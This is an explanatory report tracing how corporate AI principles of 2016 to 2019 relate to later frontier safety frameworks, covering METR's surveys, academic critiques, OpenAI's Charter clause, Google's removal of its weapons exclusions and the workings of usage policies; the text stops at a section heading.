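# From corporate AI principles to frontier safety frameworks: what was kept and what was changed

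## Corporate AI principles, frontier safety frameworks and the complaints about principles

Corporate AI principles are short public statements of the values a company promises to follow in its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies published the best-known ones between 2016 and 2019. Frontier safety frameworks are newer, longer and more technical. They describe how developers of frontier models will find and manage severe risks from those models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023.

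Corporate AI principles and frontier safety frameworks both began as voluntary promises that companies wrote about their own conduct. Google and Microsoft have each published both kinds of document. By 2019, academic critics had explained in some detail what was wrong with the principles, and readers can raise the same complaints about the frameworks.

### The principles of 2016 to 2019

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its members adopted an early joint list of tenets, in which they agreed, among other things, to try to spread the benefits of AI to as many people as possible, protect privacy and security, and oppose uses of AI that violate international conventions or human rights.

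Individual companies followed in 2018. In January, Microsoft named six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. IBM published three in May: the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, data and the insights from it belong to their creator, and AI systems must be transparent and explainable. In June, Google set seven objectives for its AI work. Its systems should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy by design and meet high scientific standards, and Google would make them available for uses consistent with the other six objectives. Google wrote this list after employees had protested against Project Maven, a US military project that the company then left, and it added a list of applications it would not pursue.

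Corporate AI principles are short. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the better-known guidelines (22 in the journal version, Hagendorff 2020) and counted 1,481 words for the Partnership on AI, 882 for Google and 75 for Microsoft, whose statement was little more than its six headings. The industry documents covered 9.1 ethical topics on average, compared with 10.5 for those written by scientists.

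Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI principles or guidelines from around the world, of which private companies had written only 19 and government agencies 18. Most (88%) had appeared after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice or fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, and solidarity appeared in only six. They saw a convergence on the five most common principles, but it seems rather limited, because they also found that issuers disagreed about how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out.

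### The frameworks since 2023

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023 and has since surveyed them several times. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems at an acceptable level. METR concedes in a footnote that nobody has agreed on what level is acceptable. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, include in their definition that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability.

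After Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the intergovernmental AI Seoul Summit. They promised to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary safeguards in place and publish such a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the sixteen already had a detailed policy. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty.

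By March 2025 METR's survey of that month listed twelve published policies. The nine additions came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM and Samsung had published similar documents that METR left out of its count. The December 2025 list has the same twelve names on it, though several companies had revised their texts in between. METR sorts the contents into nine elements:

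| Element | What the company sets down | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 11 | 12 |
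| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release for lack of safeguards | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model for lack of safeguards | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that avoids underestimating the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy itself | 10 | 12 |
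| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 | 12 |

In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. The 2018 statements did not tie deployment to a capability threshold in this way.

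METR's counts record whether an element is present, which is a fairly low bar. xAI is credited with capability thresholds for a text on thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The accountability row covers intentions to set up oversight, so its score of twelve out of twelve does not mean that all twelve companies have working oversight. METR also helped to launch the idea it is surveying, but it prints each company's own wording, so readers can check the counts themselves.

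The principles and the frameworks also differ in subject. METR finds that the most common dangers in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Google, Microsoft and IBM statements of principles do not discuss existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across most tasks). Hagendorff reported the same of all the guidelines he reviewed, but that is too strong, because they included the Asilomar principles of 2017 and OpenAI's Charter of 2018, which both address the dangers of very advanced AI.

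### Five complaints about the principles

Much of the criticism starts from a comparison with medicine. Reviewers had noticed that AI guidelines were converging on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The similarity seemed encouraging because the medical principles have had real influence on doctors. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

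Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which it rewrote its norms after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Medicine's methods for putting principles into practice, such as ethics committees, accreditation and peer review, have been tested. Doctors are also legally and professionally accountable, and can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence.

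Hospitals and drug companies also try to make money, but Mittelstadt argued that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients and research participants, whereas the rules on AI were patchy. He allowed that a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users would change his verdict.

Together with the surveys by Hagendorff and by Jobin and colleagues, these contrasts yield five complaints.

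1. The wording is too vague to be broken. Mittelstadt calls "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts: people hold conflicting views of what they require, in good faith, and the conflict surfaces only when somebody has to apply them. A company that promises fairness also decides what fairness meant. Transparency, the most frequent principle in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, is a good example. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the way they use data, others the mere fact that they use AI. A company could do the last, refuse the first and truthfully claim to have kept its word.

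2. Nothing sets off an action. A principle names a value and leaves open the event after which someone has to do something. Mittelstadt treats this as a problem of method, since developers must translate principles into requirements as they see fit, without the committees and precedents on which a hospital can draw. Hagendorff asks what it would even mean to implement justice in an AI system, and finds genuine technical explanation in only two of his 21 guidelines, neither of which he classes as an industry text. Google's safety objective shows the gap. The company undertook to build and test its systems for safety but named no test result that would delay a launch.

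3. Nobody is answerable. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely define responsibility or accountability. Issuers variously put the burden on developers, designers, institutions or "industry", and left it unclear who should enforce oversight. Mittelstadt adds a practical difficulty: large teams build these systems, and people can rarely trace a fault to one member or one decision. Google promised systems that would be accountable to people, with chances for feedback and appeal, and did not name the person or office inside Google that would answer for a failure. Some companies did set up ethics boards to advise on such matters.

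4. Nobody outside can check. Companies often develop AI behind closed doors, as Mittelstadt puts it, without public representation. Hagendorff draws here on the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, which described corporate guidelines as a "trust us" form of self-governance. The documents themselves bear this out in one respect. When Jobin and colleagues looked at how issuers proposed to achieve transparency, they found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits. Private companies mostly suggested technical solutions, which a firm can apply without letting anyone in.

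5. The company can ignore or rewrite the text without penalty. Signing up to a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing", in Mittelstadt's words, and can improve their reputation at once. Hagendorff makes the same point in *AI virtues* (2020), where he finds that breaches of such codes have "no or very minor consequences". Take the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two large professional bodies in computing. The heaviest formal sanction it can impose on a member is expulsion, and since programmers in most countries need no licence, an expelled member can go on working as before. A company with its own principles does not face even that. It can also amend them as cheaply as it can break them, because no other party has to agree.

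The fifth complaint is partly political. Mittelstadt and Hagendorff both argue that voluntary ethics gives lawmakers a reason to delay regulation, and Hagendorff singles out the Partnership on AI as a membership companies can point to when they want to look serious about being regulated. Neither shows that a particular law failed for this reason, so the claim is better read as an account of incentives.

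Google's departure from Project Maven is evidence on the other side, since employees did make the company face consequences for work they considered wrong. Hagendorff and Mittelstadt both mention the protests, but Hagendorff remarks that fear of reputational damage could also explain the withdrawal. Mittelstadt considers such pressure too unreliable to protect the public, because it lasts only as long as people are paying attention and the employees who apply it risk their careers.

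### What a code did to developers' decisions

Surveys of documents can establish what companies wrote, but they are much weaker evidence of what anybody did as a result. For that, the critics rely on an experiment. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM's code, which the association had just updated for the first time since 1992.

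The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and were randomly split into two groups. The control group of 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 78 read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

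Everyone then worked through eleven short scenarios in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" in each. Most of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. The topics included how much user data to collect, whether to report a problem and how honest to be with a customer. Two scenarios resembled well-known scandals. In one, a developer could take company data home, as in the dispute between the self-driving car firm Waymo and Uber. The other involved software that behaves differently under inspection, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars.

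The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven scenarios, for students or professionals. The result held when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the material. In a press release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill still called it admirable for the ACM to maintain a robust code, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

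The study's data do not support Hagendorff's reading that the effectiveness of ethical codes is almost zero. In the scenario on user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code (28%) chose the first option, against 15 of the 34 without it (44%). If a gap of that size is not significant, the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and McNamara and colleagues list sample size among the study's limits. They also measured what people intended to do in an imagined job, with only two options to choose from. The control group had been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the comparison measures only what the text of the code adds to a general appeal.

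This experiment does not directly test corporate AI principles. The ACM code addresses individual professionals, while Google's principles were supposed to steer decisions about products and contracts that no single programmer makes. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies of other professions in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may reconcile these results. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

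After the questionnaire, 19 of the 63 students mentioned that they had recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of those 19 was willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. The researchers did not control who knew the story, so perhaps students who follow such news are more careful anyway. Still, this incidental finding suggests that a concrete case with known consequences may influence developers when an abstract rule does not.

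### The defence of principles as a first step

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues make a modest case for the principles, treating agreement on them as important but "only a starting point". They accept that the principles are often too broad to guide practice, and they too draw on medical ethics to show this. They recommend focusing on tensions, where two accepted values conflict. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, a news item on a related report, gives the example of automation, which can make people's lives more convenient but also work against their self-actualisation and dignity. In the same item, Stephen Cave, a co-author of the 2019 paper, welcomes the attention that companies and governments were paying to principles, but adds that "principles alone are not enough".

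Jobin and colleagues describe a conflict between fairness and privacy that is a bigger problem for developers. Larger and more varied datasets may help remove bias from a system, but people also want more control over their own data, so a company that has promised both fairness and privacy has to choose how much of each to give up. Only someone who already accepts both principles will see this as a problem, which is probably the best argument for having written them down.

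Critics and defenders disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Mittelstadt himself granted that the initiatives can focus public debate and raise awareness among developers. The main disagreement is over whether companies would take the second step unprompted. He doubted it, because ethics costs money and commercial pressure discourages it. He wanted binding and highly visible accountability structures, documentation of models and datasets, independent audits, and licences for the developers of high-risk systems. Hagendorff asked for much more technical detail and cited as a model a proposal for standard datasheets, in which the makers of a training dataset record how and why they collected the data. Some of these demands closely resemble items on METR's list of framework elements, but the resemblance alone is poor evidence that those elements came from the ethics literature.

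## Where the frameworks came from

Google and Microsoft published AI principles in 2018 and frontier safety frameworks several years later. That order does not establish that the frameworks developed from the principles. Any resemblance could also come from writers facing the same problem or borrowing from the same outside source.

A link between a framework and a company's earlier principles is documented if the company's own text or its staff connect the two. If both documents contain a similar device but nobody has shown that one borrowed it from the other, the evidence supports only a parallel. Some companies have neither a documented link nor a parallel. A link may also cover only part of a framework. A company can truthfully present its framework as serving its old values even if it found the central mechanism, the if-then commitment, elsewhere. An if-then commitment is a promise that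 if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has the clearest documented link between its corporate AI principles and its frontier safety framework. When Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it described Google's AI Principles as the core of its approach and presented the framework as a way to keep meeting those commitments as its models became more capable. For the method, it pointed to a newer discussion of "responsible capability scaling", meaning policies that strengthen safeguards as a model's abilities grow. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies of this kind.

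Microsoft's framework is linked to its AI principles less directly, through a layer of internal rules. In its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft explains that its frontier models also fall under the company's general AI governance programme, which covers a broader set of risks. Microsoft had built that programme to carry out its six principles of 2018. The immediate reason for the framework was a promise Microsoft made at the Seoul summit.

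Both companies have an interest in looking consistent, and they can easily mention an old commitment in a new document. Google's announcement is good evidence of how the company wanted readers to understand the framework, but weaker evidence of which documents the drafters used.

### Anthropic, biosafety levels and METR

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so it had no principles from 2018 to build on. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The lowest of the four biosafety levels covers microbes that are not known to make healthy adults ill, and it requires only ordinary good practice. At level 4, which covers exotic and often fatal agents, staff handle the agents inside sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their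 own air supply.

A laboratory identifies the organism, finds its level and applies the matching precautions before work starts. In Anthropic's version, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, assigns it a level, and applies the security and deployment safeguards for that level. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic placed its then-current models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that reached ASL-3.

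The analogy with biosafety levels is imperfect. Microbiologists can often draw on past infections when they assign an organism to a level, whereas a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, and the tests may miss something. Biosafety levels also exist to keep organisms inside the laboratory, but Anthropic wants to sell access to its models, so it needs safeguards that still work when millions of people are using the models.

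METR, then called ARC Evals, contributed the broader idea of a responsible scaling policy. When Anthropic announced its own policy, it credited the group with originating this type of document and inspiring its approach, and thanked the group for help with tests of autonomous capabilities. The documented sources of Anthropic's policy are therefore biosafety and METR, not the earlier corporate AI principles.

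Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders may also have brought ideas with them from OpenAI's Charter. They were working at OpenAI when it published the Charter in 2018, but that shows only that they had the opportunity, and Anthropic's own account traces the policy to other sources.

### The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter is a single page of principles under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the text is as general as other statements of its time. Under long-term safety, however, OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions, and it promises to stop competing in certain circumstances.

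OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. It would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The better-than-even threshold in OpenAI's Charter makes the trigger look more precise than it is. The Charter does not name anyone to estimate the probability. If one forecaster puts the rival's chances at 45% and another at 55%, they disagree about whether OpenAI has to stop competing, and neither is likely to have full access to the rival's research. "Success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. "Value-aligned" is as open to dispute as "fairness", and OpenAI would presumably judge it when a favourable verdict on its competitor would most harm its own interests.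 The two-year figure is also only an example of a possible trigger.

The promised action is no clearer. To stop competing, OpenAI might have to end its AGI research, stop training larger models or withdraw its products. Assistance could mean lending staff and computing power, or handing over its models. The Charter does not cover what happens if two rivals qualify at once or if a rival does not want help, although a case-by-case agreement would need the rival's consent. OpenAI also does not promise to announce when the condition is met, so if it kept competing, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its promise or decided that no rival qualified.

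Despite these gaps, the clause in OpenAI's Charter is an if-then promise, published more than five years before the first frontier safety framework. Its condition concerns a rival's progress, while the frameworks mainly look at what a company's own model can do. It would also have OpenAI give up the lead altogether, whereas a company that crosses a capability threshold under a framework can usually add safeguards and continue. Like the Charter, some later frameworks make a commitment depend on what rival developers do. But some of their competitor clauses work in the opposite direction and let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones.

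### What OpenAI has done with the clause

OpenAI still relied on the clause publicly in February 2023. Its post *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a non-profit among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The post also called for independent audits before the release of new systems, and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release or withdraw a model from use. Frameworks would soon cover these kinds of decisions. OpenAI presented both the clause and the standards as answers to the dangers of AGI, though it did not derive the standards from the clause.

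OpenAI never defined the clause more fully, although it did define AGI more closely for another purpose. A provision in its agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the provision's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's revenue-share payments independent of its technological progress, and Willison concludes that the provision is dead.

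OpenAI accepted a measurable test, and later an outside referee, where a commercial partner had money at stake. It added neither to the Charter's promise, probably because nobody was in a position to insist on them. Willison found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019, the date of an archived copy.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that omit the Charter's promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest equivalent to the promise is under resilience, where Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that it has solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a prediction, and it specifies no event that would trigger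 the collaboration. It is broader than the Charter in one respect, since OpenAI might have to wait even when no rival is ahead of it.

In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compares OpenAI's Charter with its new principles for Euronews and reports that the company will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That is a reasonable reading, since the new principles omit the Charter's clause on stepping aside, but Altman does not announce that the clause or the Charter has lapsed. He promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change" but does not explain this change. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. The Charter nevertheless remained in place, and *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a September commentary by Tech Trenches,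 still quotes the Charter's definition of AGI as current.

That definition matters because the clause covers only a rival that nears AGI before OpenAI does. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the GPT-6 Astra model by welcoming the "AGI era" and added that he personally thought OpenAI was there, according to Tech Trenches, which cites Axios. If the company adopted his view, the clause could no longer apply. Tech Trenches objects that the launch materials did not show how the model met the Charter's definition. The materials also omitted GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, although the newsletter accepts that even a high score would not prove AGI.

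OpenAI's recent statements about rivals mention both cooperation and competition. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relays The Information's report on a staff briefing, so it is weak, third-hand evidence. Altman reportedly described a scenario in which the main laboratories merge or pool their research in an international consortium, which would go further than the Charter's offer of assistance. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

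In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also consider national and human perspectives and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Still, their emphasis is far from that of the Charter, which treated competition late in AGI development as the danger.

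### The Preparedness Framework and the White House commitments

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) repeats, almost word for word, the Charter's statements that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity and that it is committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe. The framework contains no trace of the clause and does not name the Charter, but the reused wording is enough to document a link between the values in the two texts.

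OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only a model that scored medium or below after safeguards could be deployed, and only one that scored high or below could be developed further. None of these conditions depended on what a rival did. The framework encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches and acknowledges that other organisations had published Responsible Scaling Policies, which is better evidence of where the thresholds came from than anything in the Charter.

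OpenAI also described its framework as "one more way" of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023. The White House had announced these commitments on 21 July for seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their systems internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that such promises followed several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House, which suggests that political pressure contributed to them.

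The July commitments covered testing, security and public reporting, all of which reappear in the frameworks. They did not specify a level of ability at which a company would have to hold a model back, but Anthropic's policy did so two months later.

### Comparisons with other industries and with emergency planning

The frameworks also resemble safety measures in much older fields. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety measures, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for example, American nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants. Those operators also answered to a government regulator that could shut a plant down. Simpson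 and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

Their paper compares AI with these industries but does not trace the origin of any framework. OpenAI's first framework shares at least one practice with power plants, the safety drill. OpenAI planned to hold drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practise their response to a fast-moving emergency and see whether it held up under business pressure. It did not credit aviation or nuclear power with the idea, so the drills are a parallel and not evidence of borrowing.

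Zhang and colleagues provide a similar case from China, where the law divides emergency response into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding when one happens, and rebuilding afterwards. They show that frontier safety policies fit the first two. A developer prepares by publishing its thresholds and planned safeguards, and monitors by repeating its tests at set intervals. China had used the four phases for natural disasters and epidemics before anyone applied them to AI. Zhang and colleagues present the fit as a reason for Chinese regulators to require such policies, and do not claim that Anthropic or OpenAI drew on Chinese law.

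Companies may well write more specific documents as they learn more about a risk, even without copying anyone, which could help explain why the later documents are more specific. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar progression for government regulation. They place requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe a particular test. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would serve its aim. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles, under close oversight, and move towards rules over time.

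The table grades each company's framework against the company's own earlier principles.

| Company | Documented link | Parallel only | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind presents the framework as a way to keep meeting the AI Principles | None | Capability thresholds, for which it cites responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | Indirect, through the governance programme it built on its 2018 principles | None | Capability thresholds |
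| OpenAI | Two statements from the Charter reappear in the 2023 framework | The "stop competing" clause and the framework's thresholds are both if-then promises | No text derives the thresholds from the clause |
| Anthropic | None | None | It had no principles from 2016–2019, and credits biosafety levels and METR |

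## From lists of forbidden applications to usage policies

Google's 2018 principles listed applications that the company itself would not pursue. Microsoft's and IBM's principles had no such list, and neither do the frontier safety frameworks. Developers now deal with weapons and surveillance mostly in usage policies, which are contract terms that restrict what customers, rather than the developer, may do with a model.

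### Project Maven and Google's four exclusions

Under Project Maven, Google supplied the US military with AI for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees, some of them senior, signed an open letter against what they called a "biased and weaponized" use of AI, according to AI Business (2018). They warned that it would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. Digital Trends later reported more than 4,000 signatures. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers resigned in May.

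Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles, which he described as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In Google's *AI Principles*, the company undertook not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
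3. surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms"
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Each exclusion has an important qualifier. "Overall" harm means harm minus the benefits, and Google reserved the right to go ahead with a risky technology if Google itself judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

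The weapons exclusion clearly covers a missile guidance system, but it is much less clear that it covers Project Maven, the contract that led Google to write the list. The principal purpose of Maven's software was to analyse video, and people decided what to do with the results. Whether the software "directly" facilitated injury depends on how many steps one allows between an image and an air strike. The employees evidently thought the connection was close enough, but Google could have argued otherwise without contradicting its own text. The list more clearly allowed military work further from the battlefield. Pichai announced the day the list was published that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, and AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) mentions cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

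The surveillance exclusion depends on norms that Google did not identify. International human rights law protects privacy in general terms, but governments disagree about how much monitoring it permits, and many run large intelligence services. A company could reasonably conclude that a programme is acceptable because it is lawful at home and resembles what other countries do. The fourth exclusion covers technologies with an unlawful purpose but leaves open what happens if a system with a lawful purpose violates people's rights.

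Google also said that when a technology had several possible uses, it would consider factors including the technology's primary purpose, how unique it was, the scale of its impact and the nature of Google's involvement. On the last factor, Google distinguished between providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer and developing a custom solution. This made it easier to justify selling an army a standard image-recognition service than building a system to the army's specifications, even if the army used both for the same purpose.

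Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, which is fair. But the list was more useful to critics than a promise of fairness because it named things Google would not build, so employees or journalists could compare a particular contract with it.

### The removal of February 2025

Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* compared the page with a copy archived a year earlier and found that it no longer mentioned weapons. In place of the exclusions, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The words about international law come almost unchanged from the fourth exclusion of 2018, but they now describe one of several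 aims of Google's oversight rather than a limit on what it would build.

In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that common standards had appeared since 2018, including frameworks from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. The second was the global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", where they believed democracies should lead. Quartz quotes their call for companies, governments and organisations with shared values to cooperate.

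Neither reason fully explains the change. Risk management standards can replace a company's own procedures, but they do not usually prohibit weapons, so they are a poor substitute for a list of exclusions. The argument about democracies supports working with democratic armed forces. Google could have made an exception for those customers and kept the rest of the list, but it also dropped the exclusions covering surveillance and overall harm. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that Google's unilateral decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Her objection also applies to other published promises, since companies can usually rewrite them.

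Google DeepMind released a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The two documents cover different dangers, so the timing does not mean that the framework replaced the list. Google still has AI principles and says the updated version guides its work (Google, 2026).

By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies, including Google, in classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho. Removing the list probably made such work easier to defend. It is less clear that the list would have prevented it, because its qualifiers allowed so much.

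### How a usage policy works

Usage policies cover similar subjects to Google's list, but there is no documented evidence that they came from it. Online services had acceptable-use terms long before 2018, and Anthropic still uses "Acceptable Use Policy" as another name for its usage policy.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use the Claude app, developers who build on the model, businesses that reach it through a cloud provider, and the end users of what those businesses build. Some prohibitions apply to everyone. Anthropic allows Claude to be used for recommendations in areas such as medicine, credit and employment, but a qualified person must review the output, and the person the recommendation concerns must know that AI was involved. Anthropic does not exclude any industry as such, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude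 to run its payroll, though not to work on missiles.

To detect breaches, Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the products, and real-time safeguards can block an output before the user sees it. Developers commonly build these safeguards with classifiers, models trained to recognise prohibited requests or answers. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, and Anthropic accepts that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Staff can detect other abuses only by looking across many conversations or accounts. For instance, a single request for a news article about the Central African Republic is harmless, but hundreds from linked accounts may be part of an influence operation.

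If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. It reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked four accounts belonging to staff and contractors of Russian state media, who had used Claude to prepare material for outlets such as RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access and lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

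Such cases also influence the rules. In October 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy, in force since 12 November, that draws on misuse it had observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revisions as clarifications. For example, Anthropic combined its existing rules against networks of fake accounts, which had been scattered across several sections, into one section. The ban on weapons development now explicitly covers guidance and control software, because people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to write it. Google's 2018 list had no comparable process for making its wording more precise in response to actual cases.

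Usage policies therefore partly answer the complaint that nothing in a statement of principles triggers action. When a classifier or an investigator finds a violation, the company can stop it within seconds or close the account. But Anthropic promises only that it "may" act, and it decides which cases to make public. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many violations it misses or tolerates.

Some customers can also get exemptions. Researchers in computer security and the life sciences may apply for access with adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes. For governments, Anthropic may tailor the restrictions themselves to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, gives the example of lawful foreign intelligence analysis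 by carefully selected agencies. Anthropic says its other restrictions still apply to governments, including those on domestic surveillance, censorship, and the design or use of weapons.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on weapons and surveillance

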